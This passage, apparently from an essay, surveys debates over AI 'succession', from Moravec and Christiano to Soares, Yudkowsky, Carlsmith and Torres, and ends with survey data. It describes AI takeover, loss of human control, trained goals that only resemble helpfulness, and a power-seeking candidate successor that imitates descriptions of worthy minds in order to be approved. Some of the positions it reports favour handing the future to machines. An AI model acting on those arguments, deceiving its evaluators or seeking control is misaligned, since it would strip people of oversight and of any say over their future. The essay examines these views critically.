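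Moravec treated succession as inevitable, whereas Shiller made it a duty. Shiller's argument works only if the new beings are conscious and happy, and if people can check this before they disappear. It also depends on resources being scarce. Humans and machines might compete for the same resources on one crowded planet, but machines that could use the rest of the solar system would gain almost nothing from our disappearance, while we would lose everything.

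Paul Christiano asked a more cautious question in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He thought that AI systems spreading through the universe could make the future good either by sharing human preferences or by flourishing on their own terms, with different preferences, in a way that people could be happy for them. He called an AI a *good successor* if building it and giving it control of the universe would be reasonable. Christiano spent most of his time on the first possibility and regarded the second as a plausible plan B. He guessed that the second would recover about 25 per cent of the value that people would lose by building unaligned AI, but said that further thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

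The range is so wide that the 25 per cent is hardly an estimate. It does show how much depends on which unaligned AI people get. Moravec never asked which kind they would get, because he expected all the machines to inherit enough from us.

Daniel Faggella, in *The Trajectory*, interviews researchers and policy specialists about how to define and create a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Hanson's condition, given in the title of his episode, is that a successor must be adaptive. That may be necessary, since a worthy successor would be of little use if it soon died out. But it is far from sufficient, because the minds that Bostrom feared, which lose everything except what helps them compete, would be extremely adaptive.

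All three of these approaches require somebody to judge the successor before it takes over. Asking the successor whether it is worthy is not enough, because its makers will have trained it on human descriptions of worthy minds, and a mind that wants power has a reason to match them. A long trial in which people kept the ability to reject it would be better evidence, but that ability is harder to keep when the candidate is more capable.

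### Wanting machine minds but not these ones

Page's charge of prejudice does not apply to some of the people most opposed to building superintelligence now. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with Yudkowsky, took the same position in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) as Yudkowsky had in 2009. He would count it as a win if strange artificial or alien minds filled the future and had their own kinds of fun, but he expects that AI nobody has successfully guided will leave no fun for anyone. He argued that even the wish to see unfamiliar minds flourish is a human value that a machine need not share.

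In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares explained why they think people would fail. Developers grow modern AI instead of crafting it, and training a mind towards one thing can leave it wanting something else. For example, they wrote, evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise come to want something that only resembles helpfulness, and would pursue it in forms that no longer involve people. They called for a worldwide halt.

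Moravec now shares Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts about control, but he concludes that we must make way for the machines, while they conclude that we must stop building them. The two sides disagree partly about whether stopping is possible and partly about what would follow a machine takeover, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect nothing of value to come of it. The loss of control strengthens their case more than his, because his confidence that machines would inherit our values rested partly on people programming them.

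The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepted much of this danger but questioned the attitude behind the warnings about it. In his 2024 essay series, *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, he pointed out that the fragility argument might apply to people too. If a powerful mind with slightly different values is enough to ruin the future, then people should fear one another's values as well as a machine's, since no two people have identical values. If everyone took that fear seriously, they would all try to seize control of the future first.

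Carlsmith did not infer that unguided AI would be safe. He thought that people with different values also share norms of tolerance, fairness and respect for one another's boundaries, and should keep to them when dealing with minds unlike their own. This is an improvement on treating every difference as a threat. It is much less useful for governing how a superintelligence treats people, because they might have no way to make it follow the same norms.

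### Torres and the question of consent

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who helped coin the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and several related movements, rejects the whole project. Torres knows these views first-hand, and describes in *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres 2026) having been an active member from 2009 to 2019.

The main objection concerns consent. Torres wrote that nearly all of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth do not want digital beings to take over. Supporters sometimes answer that people would change their minds if they understood how good the future could be. Torres considers this highly dubious, because most people have no wish to become software or colonise other galaxies. Torres also complains that the optimists have not thought about how power would pass from people to machines, and asks whether the attempt could lead to war.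 Torres offers war as a prediction of what might happen and advocates only debate and persuasion.

Torres aims the argument at safety advocates as well as accelerationists. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Scott Alexander contrasted giving scientists the time and resources to solve alignment, the problem of making AI want what people intend, with banning smarter-than-human AI forever, which he thought would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Alexander supports a plan, *AI 2040*, which in Torres's hostile account ends with people willingly giving all power to virtuous superintelligences. The contrast in Alexander's letter leaves out many other possibilities, such as a ban that later generations could lift, or a future with very capable machines that never govern anyone.

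Torres calls both Alexander and Yudkowsky "pro-extinctionists", which sounds absurd for Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a book against building superintelligence. Whether the label fits depends on what counts as extinction. Suppose that over 200 years everyone freely chooses to upload and people stop having biological children. Our species would be gone, though nobody had been killed. Torres counts that as extinction, while a transhumanist would say that humanity had grown up. Using the same word for this and for a massacre hides a difference that matters enormously to the people involved. But Torres is right that everyone is unlikely to make the same choice. Those who refused would have to live among minds far more powerful than their own. Moravec proposed supporting them with a pension, though he knew it could not last.

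The participants have kept different parts of Moravec's case:

| Who | What they keep | What they drop or change |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Inevitability, and pride in the machines as offspring | Built-in obedience; he wants some AIs to be citizens and change to be voluntary |
| Hanson | Descent, and freedom for the descendants to change | The separation of genes from culture |
| Effective accelerationists | Inevitability and expansion | The family comparison |
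| Prisco | Expansion, consciousness and merging | The admission that merged minds stop being human |
| Shiller | The good of replacement | Inevitability; he requires better lives instead of descent |
| Christiano and Faggella | Willingness to hand over the future | Automatic trust in whatever machines arrive |
| Soares and Yudkowsky | The good of a universe full of strange minds | Inevitability, and inheritance without deliberate effort |
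| Torres | None of it | Everything, with consent as the main objection |

### What surveys have asked

Torres's figure of 8.3 billion is the world's population, not a poll result. The best-known survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 respondents. The median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 per cent. That figure is a forecast and doesn't measure how many respondents would object to such an outcome, since someone who agreed with Sutton could think it likely and welcome it.

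A poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, in autumn 2025, came closer to the question. About 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The pollsters did not ask about Moravec's future, but most of the 64 per cent would presumably reject it, because people would not control the machines that succeeded them.
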